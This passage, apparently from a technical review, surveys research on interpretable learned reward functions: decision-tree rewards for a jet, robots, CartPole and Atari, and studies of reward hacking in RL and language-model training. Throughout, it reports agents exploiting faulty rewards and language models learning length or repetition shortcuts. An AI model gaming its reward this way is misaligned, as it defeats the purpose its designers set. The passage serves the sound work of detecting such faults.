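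Leaf 16 has the opposite problem. It covers steps whose true rewards vary widely, including several very low ones, and the tree gives them all the same value. Bewley and colleagues think a better tree would split this leaf again, perhaps at an altitude of 50. If so, a jet in leaf 16 can drop below the safe altitude and lose no reward until it enters another leaf. Anyone who believes that altitude should always matter can also find this gap without the true reward, by listing which of the 17 leaves are reached without a test of altitude.

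The tree's rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the true rewards over all the recorded steps, but a reader could not infer the existence of either leaf from that figure.

### From one flight back to the preferences

A single score can be explained by listing the tests between the root of the tree and the leaf. Bewley and colleagues did this for flight 191, one of the few that broke the altitude limit. Its 20 steps pass through leaves 16, 15, 11 and 7. For the first 16 steps, the reward gradually rises as the jet closes to a distance between 43.3 and 73. Then the jet drops below an altitude of 50 and the reward falls sharply. They presented the explanation as a short text, laid out like a nested computer program, that lists which tests applied at each step and how the reward changed.

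This local explanation is a path through the tree, and the tree is the global explanation, so the two agree on every possible input. A surrogate cannot guarantee this. Because the agreement is built in, it is not evidence that the reward is right. With the delivery robot, a conflict between local and global rankings pointed to the fault. A tree cannot conflict with its own paths, so comparing them cannot reveal a fault in this way.

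Other local methods can still disagree with the tree. Its reward is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a saliency map would be blank. Counterfactual edits suit a tree much better because each leaf covers a box in the space of features. A program can measure the distance from a state to every box with a higher reward and pick the nearest, without using a gradient that could mislead the search. The edited state may still be impossible in flight, because many of the 30 features depend on one another.

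A tree learned in this way can also be traced back to its data. Leaf 1, one of the low-altitude leaves, contains 30 steps from four flights. Its reward is the average of those flights' estimated returns per step, weighted by the number of steps each spent there. The estimates come from the preferences. To explain why leaf 1 has a much lower reward than its neighbour, leaf 2, Bewley and colleagues looked for preferences that compared a flight through one with a flight through the other. They found 49, and in every case the evaluator had chosen the flight that stayed out of leaf 1.

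The trace offers much more than a saliency map can, because it shows the evidence for a reward as well as the reward itself. A designer who found that a rule depended on a few doubtful comparisons could ask the evaluator to look at them again. But the trace shows only that flights through leaf 1 did worse. If those four flights had also shared some other fault, the same 49 preferences would have supported the altitude rule just as well.

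### What a readable tree leaves out

The tree can only test features that someone has chosen to include, and Bewley and colleagues call this choice crucial. Their 30 features included everything in the three true rewards, so a correct tree was at least possible. Real pilots may care about things that no engineer thought to measure, and the tree would then have to use whatever measured features correlated with them.

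The tree also describes only the agent's reward. The agent chooses each manoeuvre using forecasts from five neural networks, which are as hard to interpret as any others. An auditor who finds a suspicious leaf still has to work out whether the jet can reach the states that leaf covers.

Bewley and colleagues judged the trees' readability from their own reading and did not test it. They had built the trees themselves and written the true rewards for the tasks. They chose to give all rewards the same sign partly because they found such trees easier to follow, an impression they describe as anecdotal. They left studies with real pilots to future work. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, still listed thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as work to be done.

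### Faults that agents did exploit

The earlier experiments by Bewley and Lecue come closer to showing whether a reader could have predicted exploitation, because agents exploited errors in some of their trees. In a survey, 62 people each compared ten pairs of clips for each of four tasks. With the resulting rewards, agents learned to balance a pendulum and land a spacecraft almost as well as they had with error-free synthetic preferences, but the other two tasks went wrong.

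In a maze with food in a top corner, the tree gave a large reward to the whole upper third, and agents solved most of the maze but stopped short of the food. Most recorded runs that reached the upper third went on to reach the food, so giving every step equal credit could not distinguish getting near the food from reaching it.

The other was a robot car that had to drive round obstacles to a goal. When the car was far from the goal and near the middle of the course, the tree rewarded it for facing more than about 123 degrees away from the goal. This too came from equal credit, because many successful drives had begun by steering away to get round an obstacle, while many failed ones had headed straight for the goal and got stuck. Trained on this reward, the car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes didn't move towards it at all.

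Path explanations helped to diagnose the problem. Bewley and Lecue compared two late episodes, both in the top 10 percent by learned reward, and found that their lists of leaves differed. In one, the car earned its reward in the leaves around the goal. In the other, it spent the whole episode in a single leaf, driving straight ahead with the goal behind it.

The agent failed at the landing task in a different experiment, where one author gave feedback while the agent was still learning. The researchers stopped updating the tree after 100 episodes. The tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. Its learned return stayed high while its true return gradually fell. In a second run, the researchers spread the same amount of feedback over 190 episodes. The new tree penalised falling faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly.

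Each of these faults was visible in the tree. A reader of the first landing tree could have noticed that it did not test speed near the ground and guessed what an agent would do. But Bewley and Lecue read the trees with the agents' paths already drawn on them, which makes a fault much easier to see. Further feedback on the agent's behaviour, not an edit to the tree, corrected the landing reward. None of these papers ran a fair test, which would give readers the tree alone and ask them how an agent might abuse it.

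### A small tree on top of a large network

Features for a jet can be made by hand, but nobody has a list of 30 measurements that captures the quality of a written answer, so Li (2025) used a network to supply the features. Li retrained the last layer of an existing 27-billion-parameter reward model to rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A decision tree then uses the differences between two responses' ratings to predict which one people would prefer. The tree is three tests deep, so it has at most eight leaves.

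It scored 95.4 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 94.3 for the original model, and it ranked first in the ranking that Li published in January 2025. So a readable final stage need not reduce accuracy, although the improvement may come more from the extra training on ratings than from the tree.

Li also fitted trees to the choices of other language models. The tree for GPT-4o split first on helpfulness, like the tree for human judges, but the tree for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B split first on verbosity. An engineer who planned to use Llama's judgements as a reward could take this as a warning that an agent might learn to pad its answers.

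The tree in Li's own reward model is less informative. It first tests whether the two responses' helpfulness ratings differ by more than about 0.03, and goes on to predict that the response rated more helpful will win. Few people would object to that rule, but the ratings come from a 27-billion-parameter network. If the network rated a response too highly, the tree's reasoning would still look sensible even though its prediction was wrong.

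## Robot rewards that pass held-out tests and fail when optimised

A learned reward can rank nearly every test pair correctly and still train a policy that fails. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies how this happens in simulated robots. Causal confusion is a model's reliance on spurious correlations in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when the model is a learned reward. Unlike ordinary overfitting, causal confusion may not lower accuracy on held-out data, because the same correlations usually hold there.

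### Three robots and 52,326 comparisons

In the first task, Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward. For Reacher it is

$$R = -\lVert p_{\text{fingertip}} - p_{\text{target}}\rVert - \lVert a\rVert^2,$$

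where $p$ is a position and $a$ is the pair of torques at the joints. The arm does best by getting close to the target without using much force.

The reward network for Reacher had 13 inputs. Five affect the true reward: the three coordinates of the gap between fingertip and target, and the two torques. The other eight are distractors, which have no effect on it: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates, and the joints' angular velocities.

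To generate preferences, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward. They then recorded it while replacing some of its actions with random ones. The chance of replacement ranged from 0 (expert behaviour) to 1 (entirely random behaviour) in steps of 0.2. The largest dataset had 324 recordings. A program compared every pair, 52,326 in all, and always preferred the recording with the higher true return. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 recordings that the network had not seen.

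This set-up made reward learning easier, with plenty of data, no labelling mistakes and every relevant feature among the inputs. The table shows the results of training policies for a million steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy of learned reward | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
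| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy that did the task correctly. So the training algorithm had worked, and the fault was in the reward. With the learned rewards, the Reacher arm folded up and spun, the feeding robot pushed the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head, and the scratching robot turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

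Held-out accuracy was a poor guide even for choosing between rewards. In Reacher, increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 pairs raised accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 percent, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, however, the same increase raised the success rate from 6 to 60 percent. When the simulated evaluator made errors, some rewards with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse policies than rewards with 98.5 percent accuracy that were learned from less data.

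On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the rewards learned from the two larger datasets did roughly agree with the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received as an input.

### How the policy leaves the data behind

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected true return and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected learned return, with the two rewards on the same scale. Then

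$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\hat R_t - R_t\bigr).$$

The last term is the error in the learned reward, summed over the states that this policy visits. Training increases the left-hand side, whether the gain comes from better behaviour or from a larger error. Held-out accuracy gives some evidence about the error on the recorded states, but little about the error elsewhere.

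In Reacher, the recordings were slightly biased towards states where the arm was moving fast and the true reward was high, so the network learned to add a small reward for angular velocity. This hardly affected its choices between recorded runs, because the velocities in them were limited. But the new policy could keep earning slightly more by moving faster and faster. No recording showed an arm spinning at such speeds, so the network had not learned that spinning was useless. The held-out pairs included folded arms, which the learned reward correctly ranked below arms that reached the target. It gave a folded arm a high score only if the arm then spun.

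The error in Feeding involved a relevant feature, the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recorded robots approached the mouth from the front. If $x$ is the distance in front of the mouth, the correct reward, $-|x|$, and the faulty reward, $-x$, are identical whenever $x$ is positive. They differ only behind the mouth, where $-x$ keeps rising. Removing the distractors greatly improved the results in Reacher but did not help in Feeding.

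### What the interpretation tools showed

Tien and colleagues used the plain gradient, following Michaud and colleagues, but calculated it at every step of a run. They plotted it next to how widely each feature varied during the run. In Reacher, the gradient for angular velocity was only slightly positive, but the range of velocities was very large, and together these explained the spinning. The gradient also showed that the network rewarded torque at one joint at nearly every step, although the true reward penalises force. In Feeding, the gradient for the gap between spoon and mouth stayed nearly constant, when it should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

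These maps explained the failures well, but they came from runs of the policy that had already failed. Calculating the gradients on the training recordings instead might have revealed the reward for torque, but the gradient for velocity would have looked negligible without the range of velocities that only the trained policy produced.

They also plotted individual features against the true reward in the training data. The plots showed the slight bias towards high velocity and the scarcity of states on the far side of the mouth. Plotting features this way needs no policy, so it could have provided advance warning. But a weak correlation is easy to ignore, and the paper's plots cover features that the authors already had reason to suspect.

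EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards, led to opposite conclusions when computed on different states. In the table, a lower number means the learned reward is closer to the true one.

| Learned reward | Distance on training states | Distance on policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Preferences with errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |
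| Preferences without errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Food hidden from the network | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| Food visible to the network | 0.165 | 0.309 |

On the training states, the larger network looked better than the smaller one, and the reward learned from faulty preferences looked better than the one learned from correct preferences. Both rankings reversed on the states the policy visited. The last pair is an exception, because when the network could not tell where the food was, its reward was far from the true one even on the training states. Its policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. EPIC would have been a useful warning in that case, but computing it requires the true reward.

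The last tool measured how far the policy had moved from the data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell recorded states and actions from the policy's, and used its outputs to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. For Feeding, it was 4.7 when the network's input included information about the food and 45.7 when it did not. Calculating it requires the trained policy but not the true reward. A high value shows only that the policy's behaviour differs from the recordings, which would also be true of a policy that improved on all of them.

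The researchers tried to penalise the policy for leaving the data by subtracting the estimated divergence from the reward, at four strengths, but performance got worse. They think the policy could also exploit the penalty, since the classifier that calculated it was a learned model too.

### Why explanations of training states miss this

A simplified version of Reacher shows what the shift in states does to both kinds of explanation. Suppose the learned reward is

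$$\hat R = -d + 0.05\,v,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the target and $v$ is the arm's speed. In the training data, $d$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and $v$ between 0 and 2. A surrogate that uses only distance, $T = 0.05 - d$, has an $R^2$ of about 0.94. Many people would accept it, especially as it agrees with the purpose of the task. But an arm that spins at a speed of 40 gets a bonus of 2 per step. The surrogate is then wrong by 1.95, nearly five times the whole range of the distance term.

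A saliency map on the training states gives the correct gradients, $-1$ for distance and 0.05 for speed. Multiplying the size of each gradient by the feature's range in the data gives 0.4 for distance and 0.1 for speed, so a reader may well conclude that speed matters little. But speed contributes 2 over the range that the spinning arm reaches.

The fault is present at every training state but looks small, so it isn't hidden in quite the way that the bonus for a covered lens was. A simple precaution would be to multiply each gradient by the range its feature could reach, instead of its range in the data. For a motor's speed, an engineer can look up the maximum without training any policy. The network in these experiments was piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate along any straight line once the inputs are far enough from the data. Running it on a few extreme inputs would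 show whether a small slope continues. This would probably have exposed the spinning, and moving the spoon past the mouth in small steps would have exposed the error in Feeding.

The fault in Itch Scratching looks harder to diagnose. The true reward depends on a combination of touching the right place, moving a minimum distance between touches and not pressing too hard. The learned reward missed this combination and gave each feature a fairly constant weight. Changing one feature at a time would show those constant weights, but a reader would have to know the task well to see what was missing. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

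### Explaining the reward again on the policy's states

The more general remedy is to train a policy on the learned reward, record the states it visits and repeat the explanation on those states. A surrogate fitted to states from the spinning arm would have to include speed. The drawback, as with the covered lens, is that someone must train a policy first and could then just watch it. The explanation can still help by showing which inputs are responsible for the behaviour. In Reacher, these were the angular velocities, which the designers could remove.

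In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for HalfCheetah alongside a policy, then used each frozen reward to train a new policy from scratch. When the first policy had more training between rounds of feedback, it performed better but the new policies performed worse. This is probably because the comparisons came to consist mostly of good running, which made the reward unreliable for an untrained policy. An explanation based only on the first policy's final behaviour would also leave out the states an untrained policy visits, so someone who plans to reuse a reward should also explain it on states from early in training.

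Looking at several stages of training can also help show when a shortcut began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes audits of language models saved at different points in training. The last saved model often showed the shortcut plainly, but someone comparing only the first and last models could mistake the point where the shortcut became obvious for the point where it first appeared.

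Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested an explanation built entirely from a trained policy's behaviour. They compared a language model's responses before and after training on a reward model, and fitted a new reward to distinguish the two sets. They then broke this reward into a weighted sum of features, each active on only a few responses. For a model that had learned to write long answers, 22 features stood out, including some for repetition and unnecessary caveats. In three test settings, the suspicious features identified exploitative responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward's score.

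That is good evidence that explanations are more useful when applied to the policy's own outputs. But the method needed roughly 100 to 500 examples already labelled as exploitative to decide which features were suspicious. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unexpected exploits, and that the method finds faults only after the training budget has been used.

### Whether one more round is enough

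Correcting a reward on the states a policy visits produces a new reward, which a new policy may exploit in other states. Tien and colleagues repeated this correction for 50 rounds. In each round they recorded ten runs of the latest policy, added comparisons involving those runs, and trained the reward and policy a little further. The reward still had very low test error, and the policy still performed badly.

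Later results are more encouraging. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between the learned reward and this substitute for the true reward narrowed with each round. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. The most reliable method kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy from its original weights each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier exploitation. The 50 rounds on robots may have failed partly because the policy was never restarted, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

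The choice of behaviour to compare the policy's with also matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from faulty hand-written rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing. They repeatedly trained a policy, collected simulated preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, and learned a correction to the reward. This method matched or beat every alternative they tested, including one that compared pairs of runs from the optimised policy. Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked.

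The same contrast might help a person who reads explanations. If every state they see comes from a spinning arm, speed hardly varies, and a surrogate could leave it out again. Mixing in states from an ordinary policy would make the effect of speed clear. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that their repaired reward for insulin dosing eventually failed when they optimised it for longer than during the repairs. An explanation based on the policy's states can presumably also go out of date as optimisation continues.

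*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that takes the policy's internal activations as input, so that the reward can follow the policy as it changes. The method is meant to reduce exploitation without retraining the whole reward model. But the same response could then get a different score later on, so an explanation of the reward would apply to only one stage of training.

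### Avoiding the cost of a full training run

One way to save effort is to reuse old data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to old responses that the current policy would be likely to write, and retrains the reward model with those weights. Doing this only occasionally was enough to beat standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. A surrogate could use similar weights,

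$$\min_T \sum_{x\in D} \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\bigl(\hat R(x)-T(x)\bigr)^2,$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of an input under the old and new policies. This still requires some version of the new policy, and it cannot supply states that are missing from the data. If no recorded arm moved faster than 2, no choice of weights will describe an arm that spins at 40.

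Searching for high-scoring answers can replace some of the training. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) uses beam search, which builds an answer step by step and keeps the partial answers that the reward model scores highest. Its method labels steps that scored higher than they deserved, then looks for internal features of the reward model that differ between those steps and normal ones. Beam search doesn't require training the policy further, but it can explore only what the existing language model can write.

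Small training runs may also help predict large ones. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and used it to predict when at least half the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model would be exploitative. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five runs of the larger model. The rewards were automatic checks on computer code, not learned models, and the researchers already had a detector for the exploits. The simulator therefore predicts when a known exploit will become common, but cannot identify an unknown one. An engineer could still use it to estimate how long a trial run must last before its states are worth explaining.

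Someone who suspects that a reward relies on a particular feature can test for this without a policy. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards for robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. On new pairs with the same colours, a standard reward for picking up the cube was 98 percent accurate. When they swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54 percent. For a reward that used camera images, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 percent, so it usually chose the wrong cube.

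The swap is a counterfactual edit applied to a whole test set, and it exposed a fault that the ordinary test had missed. Hwang and colleagues then trained rewards on preferences that came with a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger". The version trained on two tasks without images was 82 percent accurate on picking up the cube after the swap. Both the swap and the stated reasons require someone to name the right feature. A reward learned as a tree lists the features it tests, and on CartPole, a simple balancing task, faults were visible in the tree before any policy had been trained on it.

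## A tree reward that revealed faults before training

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Learn Interpretable Reward Functions?*, learned rewards as trees for CartPole, gridworlds made of handwritten digits, and two Atari games. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole hinged on top of it upright. Kalra and Brown changed many of the experiments for the final version, *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024). Its main claim is that a person can discover that the reward is wrong by reading the tree, without training a policy on it.

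Trees grown by splitting rules, like those for the jet, need features designed by hand. Kalra and Brown wanted a tree that could learn from raw pixels, so they used a differentiable one, which gradient descent can train all at once.

### Soft routing and hard routing

A node in an ordinary tree sends each input either left or right. A node in a differentiable tree sends it both ways, in shares that add up to 1. The share that node $i$ sends left is

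$$p_i(x) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(x\cdot w_i + b_i)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w_i$ holds one learned weight for each feature or pixel, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is. If $x\cdot w_i+b_i$ comes to 0.5, the node sends 62 percent left when $\beta=1$ and 99 percent when $\beta=10$. For the Atari games, each node first passes the screen through a small convolutional layer.

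The share that reaches leaf $\ell$, written $P^\ell(x)$, is the product of the shares along the path to it. Each leaf has learned probabilities $Q^\ell$ over a list of reward values $\mathbf{R}$ that the designer supplies. The reward is a weighted sum over all the leaves:

$$\hat R_{\text{soft}}(x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\,\bigl(Q^\ell\cdot\mathbf{R}\bigr).$$

The list can contain every allowed value, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, or only a minimum and a maximum, in which case a leaf can take any value between them. The tree learns from pairwise preferences through the Bradley-Terry model, as a network would.

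Every input reaches every leaf, so no single path accounts for a soft reward. Kalra and Brown therefore also tried a hard version, which returns only the reward of the leaf with the largest share.

The soft and hard rewards can differ a lot. Suppose the root of a two-level tree sends 60 percent of an input left and the rest right. The left node passes 55 percent of what it receives to a leaf worth 1 and the rest to a leaf worth 0. The right node passes 90 percent to a leaf worth 0.2 and the rest to a leaf worth 0.8. The four leaves receive shares of 0.33, 0.27, 0.36 and 0.04, so the soft reward is about 0.43. The hard reward is 0.2, the value of the third leaf, which has the largest share. A reader who took the likelier turn at each node would reach the first leaf and expect a reward of 1.

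Sharper nodes bring these numbers closer together. But training fits the soft reward, so the hard version is a kind of surrogate for it, and its fidelity needs checking like that of any other surrogate.

### Heat maps and synthetic traces

The CartPole tree has only two inputs, the cart's position and the pole's angle, so Kalra and Brown could plot the share that each node sends left for every combination of the two. For small images, they drew a heat map of how much the share changes when each pixel switches on. Both plots are global explanations because they describe what a node does with any input.

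The Atari nodes take in four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels through a convolutional layer, and no simple map describes them. Kalra and Brown instead ran game states through each node, sorted them by the share of each that the node sent left, and showed the first and last. They call the sorted sequence a synthetic trace, although its states are real. Each state is a local example of what the node does, and the sequence is an approximate global account of the node.

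This has much the same weakness as explaining a classifier through a few representative inputs, because the trace cannot show a situation that is missing from the pool of states. The two states at the ends also differ in many ways, so the reader has to guess which difference the node responds to.

### Digits, and what depth does to a tree

In the gridworlds, each square shows a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset, and the true reward for entering a square is the value of its digit. The tree learned only from pixels and comparisons between paths, without reward labels for individual images.

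With the digits 0 to 3, a tree with two levels gave rewards of about 0.05 for a 0, 0.53 for a 1, 2.14 for a 2 and 2.96 for a 3. Its heat maps were fairly easy to read, and one node picked out 1s by the vertical stroke in the middle. The leaves show that a 1 got only about half its proper reward, but this did almost no harm. Policies that used the soft reward earned 99.0 percent of the best possible return, compared with 99.5 percent for a convolutional network. The rewards were in the right order and roughly the right distance apart, which was evidently enough for the policies to perform well.

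Another tree, whose designers supplied the full list of rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead of a range, did worse. Its leaves failed to specialise, with two always giving 0 and the other two always giving 3. This fault was just as visible, and policies trained on the tree earned only 72 percent of the best return.

For all ten digits, Kalra and Brown used a four-level tree with 15 internal nodes and 16 leaves. The root separated digits with straight vertical lines from rounder ones, but 2, 3, 5 and 8 could go to either side depending on the handwriting. A reader has to combine four similarly loose descriptions to say what a leaf rewards. Kalra and Brown judged in the 2023 version that this tree could still be explained, but concluded in the final version that deeper trees are harder to interpret.

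The hard reward also drifted further from the soft one. The table shows how many held-out comparisons each kind of reward predicted correctly.

| Digits | Levels in tree | Soft reward | Hard reward | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 96.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| 0 to 9 | 4 | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |

The deeper tree was harder to read, and what a reader could trace through it reflected the learned reward less accurately.

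### CartPole and silent misalignment

The true reward in CartPole is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. Kalra and Brown compared recordings of a policy that acted at random. Under such a policy, the pole usually falls long before the cart has gone 2.4 units, so the cart's position rarely decides which recording is better. They knew this in advance and hoped that the tree would show it.

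The heat maps showed that the nodes sorted states mostly by the angle of the pole. States with a nearly upright pole went to a leaf worth 1, and there was no clear boundary at 2.4 units in either direction. Anyone who knew that the cart had to stay within those limits could see that the reward lacked this rule.

In the final version, policies trained on the tree scored 200 when the cart started in its normal position. When it started near the edge of the track, they scored about 8, while policies trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, meaning that the learned reward is wrong but the agent's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal it. An engineer who had read the tree would have known to test the policy near the edge as well as from normal starts.

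A local method could also have found this fault. The engineer could take a state with an upright pole, move the cart to 3 units from the centre, and see that the reward stayed near 1. Thinking of that edit requires knowing that position should matter, but so does noticing that a boundary is missing from a heat map. CartPole barely needs a tree, because a reward with two inputs fits on a single plot, whatever kind of model computes it. Kalra and Brown discovered that a neural network trained on the same comparisons was also misaligned by training policies on it.

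### Breakout and the missing bricks

In Breakout, the true reward comes when the ball knocks out a brick. The traces showed that the tree instead rewarded states according to how many bricks were already missing. The trained agents appeared to play normally despite this apparently serious error, which rewards the agent again at every step for bricks it destroyed long ago.

A short calculation suggests why. Let $h_k$ be 1 if the ball destroys a brick at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N_t$ be the number of bricks missing at step $t$, which is the sum of all the hits so far. If the game went on forever, an agent rewarded with $N_t$ at each step would have the return

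$$\sum_t \gamma^t N_t = \sum_k h_k \sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^t = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_k \gamma^k h_k.$$

The right-hand side is the return for hits multiplied by a constant, so counting missing bricks would rank all policies exactly as counting hits does. This is another case of potential shaping, combined with a change of scale.

The real game differs from this in ways that could matter. Bricks in higher rows are worth more points. The game also ends when the player runs out of lives, so rewarding the number of missing bricks gives the agent an extra reason to stay alive once most of the wall is gone. After the last brick disappears, a new wall replaces the old one and the number of missing bricks falls back to 0. A very good player rewarded for missing bricks would therefore do well to leave one brick standing and keep the ball in play.

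No agent in these experiments was good enough to face that choice. A full wall is worth 432 points, and the best tree-trained policy in the 2023 version averaged 65. So the fault did not show in the agents' behavior partly because they were weak, and a stronger agent trained on the same tree might have exposed it.

The same pattern had appeared years earlier in rewards learned by neural networks. Brown and colleagues developed trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), which became the neural network baseline for the tree experiments. For each of their networks, they searched recorded games for the states with the highest and lowest learned reward. In Breakout, many bricks were gone in the highest-scoring state and none in the lowest-scoring one. The occlusion map for the highest-scoring state put most of the weight on the remaining bricks. Brown and colleagues took pictures like these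 as a sign that the networks had learned relevant features, which is also a fair reading. Whether a reader sees a sensible feature or a misaligned reward depends largely on whether they ask if the agent should be rewarded for broken bricks once or continually.

### Beam Rider and the yellow flash

Beam Rider is a shooting game in which the player's ship moves between beams of light and fires at approaching enemies. Strangely, one node in the tree sent states where a shot seemed about to hit an enemy to a leaf worth 1, and states where it had just hit one to a leaf worth 0.

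The screen flashes yellow when an enemy explodes. Kalra and Brown found that it also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. They suspect that the tree learned to assign low reward to every flash, which would be a case of causal confusion. An easy test would be to recolour the flash in a few frames and run them through the tree again.

In the final version, agents trained on the learned reward hid from the enemies and never fired. This fits the fault well, since destroying an enemy earned the lowest reward available. The range of rewards probably mattered too. Kalra and Brown set it from 0 to 1, so staying alive in Beam Rider can never reduce an agent's total reward. They treat these limits as arbitrary because adding a constant to a reward does not change the best policy, but the sign of the reward matters when an episode can end early, as in the jet's landing task.

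Even a reader who spots the fault cannot tell from the leaves alone that an agent will hide. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent earns 0.5 per step while the screen is quiet. If it fires, it earns 1 on each of the five steps the shot takes to arrive, then nothing during a three-step flash. Firing therefore earns 5 over eight steps, or about 0.63 per step, so the agent should keep shooting. If the flash lasts six steps, firing earns only about 0.45 per step and the agent should stop. The tree is the same in both cases, so the reader would have to add up rewards over time to predict the behaviour.

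### Returns with the soft and hard rewards

The 2023 version gives reason for caution about the Beam Rider fault, because several agents trained on trees with that fault played well. Kalra and Brown had noticed that part of the first tree received no states at all, so they trained a second tree with a penalty on uneven routing:

$$C = -\lambda\sum_i \tfrac12\Bigl(\log\alpha_i + \log(1-\alpha_i)\Bigr),$$

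where $\alpha_i$ is the average share that node $i$ sends left, and $\lambda$ gets smaller deeper in the tree. The penalty is lowest when each node divides its inputs equally. The second tree used all its leaves, and its traces showed a similar problem with the flash.

The penalty can make rare faults harder to find. A node that separated states where the cleaning robot's lens is covered from all other states would send only 1 state in 10,000 down one branch. Its term in the sum would be more than six times that of a node with an even split. Training would therefore discourage the kind of node that could reveal the exploit.

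The table shows the average true score over 100 games for policies trained with PPO for 50 million frames. The random scores come from *Agent57* (2020), a paper on an agent that plays 57 Atari games.

| Reward used for training | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft | 5,212 | 65.5 |
| Tree, hard | 726 | 45.2 |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 793 | 21.3 |
| Tree with penalty, hard | 3,229 | 24.2 |
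| T-REX network | 4,743 | 55.2 |
| None (random play) | 364 | 1.7 |

The best tree beat the network on both games using the soft reward, which mixes all the leaves and cannot be traced to one of them. The table gives no measure of variation between training runs. With the hard reward, the agent received exactly the leaf's reward for an exploding enemy, and the score on Beam Rider fell by 86 percent. But with the penalty, the hard reward did about four times as well as the soft one, so the fault may not always do harm when the agent receives the leaf's reward.

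The CartPole results are also inconclusive. In the 2023 version, policies trained on the hard reward scored about 162 and those trained on the soft reward about 69. In the larger digit gridworld, policies trained on the soft reward did better, earning 97 percent of the best return against 93 percent for the hard reward. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards can be too coarse to learn from in complex games, since a tree with four leaves can give only four different rewards. They describe a tension between guiding an agent smoothly and keeping the reward readable to a person.

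For the final version, they trained the Atari agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic), another standard algorithm, for 10 million steps. Every average they report for Beam Rider is below the score for random play, including the one for the T-REX network. One would expect scores that low from agents that never fire. The final version has no comparison with an agent trained on the true reward, but it seems unlikely that A2C was too weak. Stable-Baselines3's *A2C Agent playing BeamRiderNoFrameskip-v4*, a pretrained agent from a widely used software library, averages about 2,955 after the same number of steps on the game's own reward. Its settings may have been different, but the learned rewards are the more likely cause of the failure.

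### What the tree foretold

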